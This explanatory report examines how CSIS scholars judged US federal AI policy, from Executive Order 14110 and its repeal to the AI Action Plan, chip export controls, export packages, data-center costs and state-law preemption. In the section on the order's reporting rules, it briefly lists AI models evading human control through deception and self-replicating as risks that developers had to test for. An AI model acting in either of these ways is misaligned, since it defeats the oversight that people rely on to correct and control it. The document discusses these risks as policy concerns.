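# How CSIS scholars have read US federal AI policy, from Executive Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan and the preemption of state laws

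## What is CSIS, and which federal AI policies have its scholars analysed?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a bipartisan, nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C. Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded it at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became independent in 1987. By its own count, CSIS has more than 275 full-time staff, who work on defence, geopolitics, economic security and technology, and global development. General Joseph Dunford became chief executive in 2026, succeeding John Hamre, who had led it since 2000.

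US federal AI policy changed direction several times after 2023. President Biden set out an approach by executive order. President Trump revoked that order, published his own plan and then moved against state AI laws. CSIS scholars commented on the main steps, often within days, and often disagreed with one another.

### The programs and the people

Much of this commentary comes from the Economic Security and Technology Department. Its first president, Navin Girishankar, worked at the World Bank and the investment firm Bridgewater before advising the deputy secretary of commerce. According to CSIS, he leads more than 50 experts and a network of over 100 affiliates. They include specialists in energy, trade and the Chinese economy, so some of CSIS's writing on AI policy is mainly about electricity bills or export finance.

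The department's Wadhwani AI Center works only on AI. CSIS opened it on 3 April 2023 as the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies. It is named after Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee who committed $5 million to create it (CSIS, 2023). The center studies how governments regulate AI, how AI affects the balance of power between countries, and how armed forces and intelligence agencies use it.

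The Strategic Technologies Program has a wider remit that includes cybersecurity, privacy, surveillance, data centers, telecommunications networks, space commerce and quantum computing (CSIS, 2025). AI affects most of these fields, and the program's directors have written about AI policy from that perspective.

James Lewis, a senior vice president of CSIS, directed its Strategic Technologies Program when Biden issued his order in October 2023. He had been a diplomat and had worked on encryption policy and controls on high-tech exports to China. Matt Pearl took over the program in January 2025. He came from the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, and had previously spent more than ten years at the Federal Communications Commission. Lewis remained affiliated with CSIS and was a non-resident senior adviser when he wrote about Trump's AI plan that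 July.

Gregory Allen came to CSIS in April 2022 from the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he directed strategy and policy. He became the founding director of the Wadhwani center a year later and started its podcast. Aalok Mehta succeeded him as director in November 2025. Mehta had led responsible AI policy at Google and, before that, US policy at OpenAI during the launch of ChatGPT; CSIS (2025) also lists posts at the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the House of Representatives. Allen remained a senior adviser until April 2026, when he announced his departure in *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* and handed the programme to Mehta. Allen now runs his own research firm, Decision Tree Research.

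The dates matter because CSIS web pages show an author's current title beside old work. For example, the October 2023 commentary on Biden's order ends with a note that gives Lewis's post at the time, but the box below it gives the later, non-resident one.

### Institutional positions and funding

CSIS publications carry a notice that the organisation does not take specific policy positions and that the views expressed are their authors' own. In *Ethics & Accountability*, CSIS explains that its scholars are independent and have a mandate to tell the truth, however controversial, provided that their work is honest and objective analysis. It also says that it does not lobby or represent outside interests before the US government, and that conflict-of-interest rules bind its staff and affiliates. CSIS does profess institutional values, including bipartisanship, the rule of law and effective government,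 but these do not settle whether a particular AI order is good.

The practice fits the principle fairly well. In July 2025, CSIS published its scholars' reactions to Trump's AI plan on a single page, each under its author's name. Lewis welcomed the plan, while the energy specialist Leslie Abrahams objected that households could end up paying for the power that data centers need. Attributing a single view to CSIS would therefore misrepresent at least one of them.

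CSIS gets its money from individuals, foundations, companies and governments. In *Financial Information*, it promises to list its donors every year and to note any specific project support on the page of the relevant publication or event. *Our Donors* covers gifts of $5,000 or more in the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025.

Many of the donors have a stake in AI policy. *Corporations*, CSIS's undated list of corporate supporters, places Amazon and the chip designer Qualcomm in the highest band, $250,000 and up. Google, Microsoft and Oracle each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Meta and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, each gave between $50,000 and $99,999, and Apple gave less than $50,000. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

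The Wadhwani Foundation is in the top band of CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* list, which is also undated. Two funders of research on the dangers of advanced AI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, are in lower bands. The governments of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each gave $250,000 or more, according to CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* list.

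Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, is a CSIS trustee. Since 2022 he has also co-chaired its AI Council, a group of executives, academics and former officials.

These lists give totals for the whole institution, so they do not show which scholar's research a given company supported. Nor are they evidence that a gift changed anyone's conclusions. The notes on individual publications and events are more useful for tracing support to particular work, but they can be very general. For a July 2025 event with Smith, CSIS disclosed only that "general support" had made it possible.

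### Commentaries, reports, podcasts and transcripts

CSIS labels its output by type, and the types differ in how much weight they can bear.

A signed commentary is short and written quickly, and it is the best evidence of what a scholar thought at a particular moment. Lewis, Benson and Frank (2023) published *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* in the same week as the order. At the time, Emily Benson directed CSIS's Project on Trade and Technology, and Michael Frank was a senior fellow at the Wadhwani center. They were judging the text before any agency had acted on it, and readers can now check their forecasts against what happened.

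The July 2025 collection is of the same type. It opens with Girishankar (2025), in *Experts React*, and contains eleven short pieces by twelve people, some of which CSIS added four days after first publication. The contributors give separate opinions and draw no joint conclusion.

Research reports take longer to produce and rest on more evidence, but CSIS has published fewer of them on the federal measures discussed here. Several of the Wadhwani center's AI reports concern other countries or international bodies, such as Hiroki Habuka's October 2025 study of Japan's approach to AI governance.

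In *The AI Policy Podcast*, which appears about every two weeks, the host often discusses the news with a colleague, and remarks made in conversation deserve less weight than a considered written argument. Other episodes are interviews with outsiders, whose remarks are evidence only of their own views. Allen's guests in March 2026 included Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Owen Larter of Google DeepMind. A few podcasts contain no conversation. CSIS notes, for example, that the audio edition of the July 2025 collection is a computer-generated reading of the written pieces, so it is not a second source.

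Event transcripts need the most care, because the main speaker is usually a guest. When Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, came to CSIS to explain the administration's AI plan, he was making the government's case for its own policy. A guest's phrase can also reappear in later commentary. On 9 July 2025, Girishankar interviewed Smith at an event titled *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*. Two weeks later, Girishankar used the phrase "golden opportunity for American AI" in his commentary on the plan, crediting Smith.

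### What an executive order can and cannot do

Three of the five main documents that CSIS scholars have discussed are executive orders, one signed by Biden in 2023 and two by Trump in December 2025 and June 2026. An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the federal departments and agencies that make up the executive branch. A president can use one to set tasks and deadlines, change how agencies buy and use technology, and tell them to begin writing regulations.

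A president's authority to issue an executive order must come from the Constitution or a law that Congress has passed. Lewis, Benson and Frank write that such orders have the force of law, but only within authorities that Congress has already approved. The classic example of a president exceeding that authority is President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1952 because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. A president also cannot use an order to repeal a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided.

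An executive order can impose duties on private companies where Congress has already given the president power over them. The common description of an executive order as binding only the executive branch, which the think tank CEPA applied to Biden's order, is right as a starting point but leaves this out. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of the most powerful AI models report safety-test results to the government. He had no comparable statute for privacy, and Lewis, Benson and Frank doubted that an order could achieve much there until Congress legislated.

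A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one, without a vote in Congress or a stated reason. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 this way on his first day back in office, in a document that also cancelled dozens of Biden's other actions. Presidents can replace related instruments, such as national security memoranda, in the same way. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump signed a memorandum that month on military and intelligence uses of AI to replace one of Biden's.

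Some results of an executive order survive its revocation. An agency normally has to go through a new rulemaking, with public notice and comment, to withdraw a regulation it has completed, and reports already published stay published. But work in progress can stop immediately, and a new president can end a policy that rests on orders alone. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

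### Preemption

States legislated on AI while Congress did not. In *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* (2025), Mehta reports that state governments considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and signed more than 100 into law. This raised the question of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

Preemption follows from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. Even if it does not, a court may find that a federal law overrides a state one, for instance because nobody could obey both, or because Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room.

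For example, in September 2003 California passed a law against sending commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it. Before the law was due to take effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which allows businesses to send such messages until the recipient opts out. The act also overrides state laws aimed specifically at commercial email, except where they ban falsehood or deception. California could therefore never enforce its stricter consent rule.

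In that case a federal rule replaced the state one. A moratorium bans the enforcement of state laws for a set period and need not replace them. The proposal before Congress in 2025 would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung (2026) argues that this went well beyond overriding state laws that conflict with federal ones, because it would have blocked existing and future state rules regardless of their aim and put no federal oversight in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but would place federal safety duties on the largest developers during that time.

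A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a regulation that a statute permits. Trump's December 2025 order therefore worked indirectly, through lawsuits, threats to withhold federal funds and a request for legislation.

### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
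- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it on the day of his inauguration.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs an order telling senior officials to write a new plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, as Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) recounts.
- 23 July 2025: The administration releases the result, the AI Action Plan, and Trump signs three related executive orders.
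- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws, to which Mehta responds in a commentary the next day.
- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes the National Policy Framework, its recommendations to Congress for AI legislation, and Allen discusses it on the podcast four days later.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order on frontier AI and security, a date that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, confirm and on which Mehta was already discussing the order on Bloomberg.
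- December 2026: Congress has passed neither a comprehensive AI law nor a general preemption of state AI laws, so federal policy still rests largely on presidential action and voluntary cooperation by companies.

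## How did CSIS scholars judge Biden's order and its repeal?

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. It sets out eight principles, which range from security and competition to workers' interests and privacy. It assigns most of the work to federal agencies, in a long series of tasks with deadlines. The main requirement for AI companies is in section 4.2, and much of the later argument about the order concerns that section.

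### The reporting duty and the compute threshold

Section 4.2 of the order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, under the Defense Production Act, from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were finding and exploiting software flaws, evading human control through deception, and helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

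Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their clusters' location and computing power.

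The order used computation to decide who had to report, because a company can work out how much computation training will take before it has a model to test. It required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department defined them, the thresholds were 10^26 operations for most models, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

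Section 4.2 required developers who crossed the threshold to report to the government. It did not ban training larger models or require government approval to release them.

### The October 2023 commentary

Lewis, Benson and Frank called the order "levelheaded". They liked that it avoided phrases such as "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and concentrated on security, privacy and discrimination. This describes the order's tone fairly but understates what its reporting section covers. Section 4 deals with self-replication and deception that defeats human control, which are both central to the worry about existential risk, even though it doesn't use the term.

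They singled out the standards for biological synthesis as an important new requirement, because many experts saw biology as the most likely source of near-term danger from AI. The order told the White House science office to draw up a framework for how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen their orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require their grantees to buy only from companies that followed it. The three authors pointed out that this requirement didn't cover research without federal funding.

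The CSIS scholars expected companies to object that reporting red-teaming results would leak trade secrets, but thought it would also push developers to consider the effects of their products more seriously. They also warned of "mission creep" because the administration was increasingly merging economic and trade policy with national security, though they added that this approach might prove prescient.

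The commentary quotes the reporting duty in words that follow the White House's fact sheet and do not appear in the order. In the quoted version, a company must notify the government when it trains a dangerous model and share the results of "all red-team safety tests". The order is broader in most respects, since it also covers plans, the custody of model weights and computing clusters. It is narrower on testing, where it requires the model's performance in "relevant" red-teaming based on NIST's guidance. The commentary also omits the compute threshold, which in practice determined which companies had to report.

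Lewis, Benson and Frank were less impressed by the rest. They wrote that governments had promoted privacy-preserving technology since the Obama years with little success, and that few people had adopted watermarking. They thought easier visa procedures would not be a "game changer" without a higher cap on skilled workers. In their view, the order raised problems concerning discrimination and workers but did not "really address them", because it mostly called for studies, principles and best practices. They called the whole order "a kind of workplan as much as a rule".

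That judgement was mostly right, though a little harsh on discrimination. David Robusto, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reviewed the order's results in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* in January 2025. He wrote that the order produced over a dozen directives for guidance, on subjects such as hiring and the screening of housing applications. But it also went beyond study by leading the White House budget office to restrict how federal agencies could use "rights-impacting" AI.

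The CSIS scholars saw Congress as the biggest obstacle to making AI safer. They argued that its failure to legislate left the administration writing roadmaps for understaffed agencies to carry out. They also doubted that the order could work without companies' cooperation, since it built on earlier voluntary commitments. Industry was divided over the order. Microsoft's Brad Smith welcomed it, while NetChoice, a coalition of trade associations and technology firms, called it a "red tape wishlist". The scholars concluded that the United States would need "durable buy-in" from business and from other countries if it wanted to regulate AI.

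### Buchanan's defence

Two White House officials, one from each administration, later gave opposite accounts of the order when Gregory Allen interviewed them at CSIS.

On 9 December 2024, six weeks before the handover, Biden's special adviser for AI, Ben Buchanan, argued in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that safety helps a technology to advance. Early railroads had many accidents, he said, and trains went faster once companies and the government agreed on safety standards. He described the administration's approach as a "light touch" without AI regulation, and said that agencies had completed all the order's tasks on time.

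The claim of a light touch fits the AI Safety Institute, which tested models only when companies agreed, better than it fits section 4.2, which told the commerce secretary to "require" reports. The order asked Commerce only to propose a regulation under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Robusto notes that Commerce did so in January 2024. This completed the task, but the Biden administration never finalized that rule or the main reporting rule, which it did not propose until September 2024.

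Allen asked Buchanan what Trump should keep if he repealed the order, as his party's platform promised. Buchanan expected "far more continuity than not", with disagreement mainly over how the policy applied to domestic agencies. Allen was open to this view. He recalled that Trump's first-term orders had also covered AI safety and standards, and that AI had been a fairly bipartisan issue at the time.

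### Kratsios's attack

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, described the order very differently on 30 July 2025. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he said that fear had driven almost all of the Biden administration's AI policy. He claimed that its officials were "manically obsessed with existential risk" and cared about nothing else, and he called the order an "assault" on the industry.

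The order's text does not support this. Only the first of its eight principles is about safety and security, and the dangers listed there are in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The second is a promise to support innovation, competition and foreign talent, and others deal with workers, civil rights and consumers. Kratsios was right that the drafters had extreme risks in mind, as the language on human control and self-replication shows, but that language takes up only a few clauses of a broad order. CSIS scholars had noticed that breadth at once.

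Kratsios also attacked the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. He said that "over 33 models" had already passed it and that it came "out of thin air" from a think tank, which he did not name. Allen said that many regulatory provisions had depended on the threshold, but he did not question Kratsios's count of models.

The count was almost certainly wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation AI models use, had a list of exactly 33 models, but its cut-off was 10^25 operations, which is the threshold in the European Union's AI Act and a tenth of Biden's. Epoch AI gives estimates for 25 of the 33, and only two are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Even if all eight models without estimates had crossed Biden's threshold, the total would have been ten.

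The dates also weaken Kratsios's argument. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above the order's 10^26 threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. No publicly released model in Epoch AI's data had therefore passed the threshold while the order was in force, although companies would have had to report training runs well before any release.

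His broader objection is stronger. Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^26, and any fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's median projection, with wide uncertainty, was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. On that projection, Kratsios's figure was about a year and a half early. But the order's drafters anticipated the problem, since they made the threshold provisional and told Commerce to keep it up to date.

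The Trump administration's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), identifies powerful models without a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. These tests measure the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but outsiders cannot check the standard, and developers cannot calculate in advance whether a model will meet it.

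### Forecasts before the repeal

No CSIS scholar appears to have published a full written commentary on the repeal of Executive Order 14110. The most detailed CSIS discussion from January 2025, the month of the repeal, concerns a different order, on data centers and energy, which Biden signed on 14 January.

Allen discussed it the same day with Joseph Majkut, the director of CSIS's Energy Security and Climate Change Program. In *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025), Majkut said the Energy and Defense Departments would each choose at least three federal sites for very large data centers. Developers would have to power them with new clean energy, such as solar, nuclear or gas with carbon capture. Building on federal land would let them avoid state and local permitting. The government would not pay for construction, and the order aimed to keep the cost of new power lines and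 plants off household bills. Majkut thought the technology companies had plenty of money but could not spend it fast enough, because connecting a large site to the grid can take years.

Allen called the order the second half of a "one-two punch". The first half was a chip export rule that the administration had issued the day before, which made it harder to build data centers abroad. The pairing is an example of what Lewis, Benson and Frank had called mission creep, with trade controls, industrial policy and national security working as one program. Allen added that Biden was using AI to speed up the move to clean energy.

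Both men expected Trump to keep the order's basic idea but change its terms. Majkut saw a "near zero" chance that agencies would be implementing the order as written a year later, but thought many of its mechanisms would appeal to an administration eager to beat China. Allen predicted that the order would survive in revised form, with less emphasis on clean energy. He added that an executive order achieves little unless the White House presses agencies to carry it out.

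They were right that the plan to use federal land would last. By April 2025 the Energy Department was asking for ideas about AI infrastructure on its own land, as Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* reports. But Allen's word "survive" was too strong for Biden's infrastructure order itself, which Trump revoked that July when he signed his own.

### What ended and what survived

Three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend or withdraw anything that conflicted with his new policy. A general freeze on new regulations stopped the unfinished rules.

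| Measure | Position in January 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | Commerce had proposed a rule but not finished it | The freeze halted it |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Commerce had proposed a rule but not finished it | The freeze halted it |
| Completed documents, such as NIST's guide to generative AI risks | Already public | Robusto expected most to remain |
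| AI Safety Institute | Rested on Commerce's existing powers | It continued, later as CAISI |
| Pilot program giving researchers computing power and data | Due to run until January 2026 | It lost its founding order, but Robusto expected existing projects to go on |
| Budget office guidance on agencies' use of AI | In force | New memos replaced it in April 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI | In force | Trump left it standing, then replaced it in June 2026 |

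Buchanan's forecast of continuity was about half right. The institute and the work on data centers continued under new names and terms, and the biggest early change was, as he had expected, in the rules for domestic agencies. But the reporting duty, the order's main requirement for companies, disappeared.

### Was the warning about executive power right?

Lewis, Benson and Frank argued that executive authority is a weak basis for regulating AI while Congress does not legislate. They did not predict that a new president would revoke the order, but the repeal bore out their argument. The reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, and some Republicans in Congress considered this a misuse of that law. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office. The AI Safety Institute survived the repeal because Commerce had created it under powers that did not come from the order.

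Their emphasis on the companies' cooperation has held up too, perhaps better than they expected. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams, the deputy director of CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, reviewed Trump's June 2026 order in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. They report that most major developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release. Voluntary testing had therefore continued after the repeal of the order that was supposed to make reporting compulsory, though its weakness is that a company can refuse.

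Trump has since also relied on an executive order, but with fewer obligations than Biden's. Under the June 2026 order, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days, according to Mehta and Williams, who doubt that the final version will change what companies do. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The law firm Pillsbury noted that Congress had only a discussion draft at that point, while California and New York had already passed laws on frontier models.

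## What did CSIS scholars praise and criticise in the AI Action Plan?

Six months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which groups thirty headings under three pillars. The first, innovation, includes cutting regulation, encouraging models that anyone can download and modify, training workers, and researching how to make AI systems easier to understand and control. The second, infrastructure, covers permits, the power grid, chip factories, and cybersecurity. The third, international policy, covers exports to allies, tighter chip controls, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and biosecurity.

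Trump signed three executive orders on the same day. One directed the Commerce Department to set up a programme of full-stack export packages. Another sped up permits for data centers and the power projects that serve them. Kirti Gupta, a non-resident adviser at CSIS, explained that this order favours federal land and offers loans, tax breaks and purchase agreements to projects with at least $500 million in private capital.

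The third order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns the language models the government buys. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, says that contractors must use models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It adds that the plan would strip references to misinformation from NIST's guide to AI risks, although the guide never specifically mentions misinformation. James Lewis, who welcomed the plan as a whole, called the order unnecessary and guessed that it was part of a political trade to win support for the rest.

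### Could the government carry it out?

Girishankar gave the plan "high marks" for ambition. He described it as a bet that deregulation would deliver safety along with innovation, and jobs along with productivity. Five things could spoil the bet, in his view:

- Unstable tariffs threatened the supply of chips and other parts, and the administration had changed its chip export controls without fully reassessing the security risks.
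- Building data centers, chip factories and power plants would take more workers than the country had, so immigration policy would have to change.
- AI could displace many workers, and the gains might be badly distributed.
- The agencies that were supposed to promote exports were scattered and had too little money.
- The White House would need an unusual degree of coordination across departments.

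Matt Pearl concentrated on the last of these. He wanted a skilled White House team to have the power to convene the agencies and settle their disputes, whether the National Security Council or another body ran the plan. He also wanted the team's decisions to be final, so that companies and allies could plan around them. He was less accurate about the plan's text, counting only two "relatively offhand" mentions of China in the documents. One of the plan's thirty headings is about countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and CSET reports that the plan also directs NIST to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives.

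The administration failed Pearl's test of finality in June 2026. It put export controls on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, after a disagreement about whether the company could deploy it safely, and Anthropic withdrew the model altogether. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the sudden ban showed that the strategy behind the export programme no longer mattered to decision-makers, according to *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of an Axios report. An unnamed industry figure feared that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could cut them off at any time. Girishankar had raised the same problem of predictability a year earlier, though about chips.

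### Would selling more or withholding more keep the US ahead?

Lewis wrote that "technology denial and export controls" would not preserve the American lead. He argued that other countries would develop AI with or without American help, so US strategy should aim to have American rather than Chinese companies supply them.

Gregory Allen focused more on enforcement when he interviewed Michael Kratsios at CSIS a week after the plan came out. Allen had argued for years that intelligence agencies should help catch export violations, as they did during the Cold War, and he praised the plan for involving them. He also cited a *Financial Times* report that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China that year.

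The two men disagreed less about restricting the machines that make chips. Lewis accepted "reasonable restraints on chip manufacturing". Allen said the first Trump administration's limits on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, had brought the highest return of any export control.

In CSIS's transcript, Kratsios played down physical smuggling. He said a rack of AI chips weighs tons, so inspectors could count the chips to check that they were still there. He worried more that Chinese companies might use data centers abroad to train advanced models. He thought operators could catch this by checking their customers' identities and watching for very large training runs, which he called "pretty easy to flag". He also defended the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, saying each sale would need a licence and the most powerful chips would stay banned.

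In November 2026 the administration went beyond customer checks with a rule to stop customers from evading chip controls by using data centers in third countries, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), which quotes *The Wall Street Journal*, companies need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to keep Chinese customers from using computing capacity there. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed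 Case* (2026).

The rule supports Allen's view that wide sales need strict enforcement. It is weaker evidence that the plan worked as a strategy, because *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The rule also does not refute Lewis's doubt that controls could preserve the American lead, since introducing a new control does not show that they can.

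### What became of the export packages?

Kratsios told Allen that the idea for the packages came from his first-term efforts to persuade other governments to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American and allied suppliers had good products but no complete offer. He argued that a technology minister abroad should not have to choose a cloud service, a model and an application separately.

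Allen asked why American companies needed the help when foreign customers were already eager to buy their technology. Kratsios answered that the order would also bring in government lenders, which had experience financing planes and ports but little with AI.

Matthew Borman, a non-resident technical expert at CSIS, asked whether an approved package would still need an export licence, and whether Commerce would leave other licence applications waiting in the meantime. He also asked whether later data-center projects would get a chance to apply, whether the technology existed to verify a chip's location without harming its performance or security, and whether Commerce had the resources for closer monitoring.

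Borman expected the government to collect and evaluate proposals within 180 days of the order, but the process took much longer. Commerce launched the programme on the order's 90-day deadline, 21 October 2025, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency in charge, did not start accepting proposals until April 2026. It had received 78 when applications closed in June, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, almost sixteen months after Trump signed the order.

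Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, answers two of Borman's questions. The chosen packages get faster export-control reviews, which implies that they still need licences. Newer projects can still take part, because a second phase, open since 30 November, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

Allen's question about whether companies need the programme remains open. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that it could end up approving deals that industry would make anyway. The software company Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that selection brings government support but not a contract. The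 programme should be judged by the sales that would not have happened without it, and two weeks after the selection it was too early to count any.

### Could poorer countries buy the packages?

Erin Murphy, then a specialist in Asian economies at CSIS, doubted that the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the US government's lender for projects in developing countries, could fill its role in the plan. The 2018 law that created the DFC directs it towards low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and towards commercially viable projects led by private companies, but many of those countries have few such projects. She wanted Congress to raise the DFC's spending cap, make it easier for the agency to buy shares in projects, and widen the list of eligible countries. Girishankar wanted a much larger fund for American AI exports, with money from the DFC and the big cloud companies, but Murphy's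 analysis suggests that money alone would not be enough.

Noam Unger and Madeleine McLean, who work on development at CSIS, supported the export drive but thought it neglected the countries where competition with China is often fiercest. Many of these countries lack reliable electricity, infrastructure and digital skills, and the order did not mention these limits. Many also want AI systems of their own, which local developers can adapt. The administration had dismissed much of the staff at the US Agency for International Development who knew how to bring new technology to such places. Unger and McLean saw no clear sign that any export package would reach developing countries.

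Their remedy is in tension with Murphy's. If Congress let the DFC lend in richer countries, the agency would find more sound projects but have less reason to pursue the difficult ones that Unger and McLean had in mind.

The largest recent deal was with Qatar, a rich country, and cleared the way for chip exports worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The November chip rule adds a licensing step for Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, all large developing markets. The concern looks justified so far, though one deal and one rule are not enough to show where the 33 consortia will sell.

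### Who pays at home?

Leslie Abrahams agreed that electricity was a bottleneck for AI and that the country needed faster permits. Her objection was to making an exception for one industry. The argument runs as follows:

1. New data centers need new power plants and transmission lines.
2. Utilities often spread the capital cost of these across all their customers.
3. The data-center order lowers technology companies' costs with cheap federal land and quick permits, but does not require them to pay for the power infrastructure they need.
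4. It also steers public loans and grants towards AI projects and away from work that would relieve the grid for everyone.
5. Households and small businesses may therefore pay more, and face a less reliable supply, to serve companies that could afford the cost themselves.

The second step matters most. If regulators make data centers pay for the lines and plants that serve them, much of the harm disappears, with or without the order. Biden's infrastructure order of January 2025 had already sought a safeguard like the one Abrahams wanted, aiming to keep such costs off household bills. Abrahams's fifth step is supported by Allen's statement in the interview that a few technology giants were planning to invest $320 billion, more than ten times NASA's yearly budget.

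Lewis, by contrast, wrote that removing regulatory obstacles was "indispensable" because local opposition was making data centers harder to build. Kratsios planned to judge success by the time between a developer's first application and the start of construction, which would not measure who paid.

Abrahams's warning has proved politically astute. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams wrote in June 2026 that opposition to data centers had become a rare point of agreement between the parties. That opposition does not show that the order raised anyone's bill. Showing that would require evidence of how individual utilities divided their costs.

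Philip Luck, who directs CSIS's Economics Program, welcomed the plan's money for displaced workers and its new research hub at the Labor Department. But he wrote that retraining programmes have a mixed record and that this effort was small relative to the disruption AI might cause. He wanted better evidence on which jobs were at risk, especially where losses might hit one region hard, as they had after earlier shocks from trade and automation. Kratsios talked more about worker shortages. The head of a company building the Stargate data center in Texas had told him that electricians were flying in from more than 40 states. Job losses and shortages can exist at once, since an office worker who loses a job to AI cannot quickly become an electrician.

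Sujai Shivakumar, who directs CSIS's Renewing American Innovation program, thought the plan was right about AI in science but needed funding. His example was the self-driving laboratory, where AI proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results guide the next one. The United States spent less than $50 million in total on such laboratories and had no directed programme for them, while Canada had committed $200 million to a single hub at the University of Toronto. He gives no period for either sum, so the comparison is rough, but it supports his point that the United States lacks a national programme.

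### Which risks are real?

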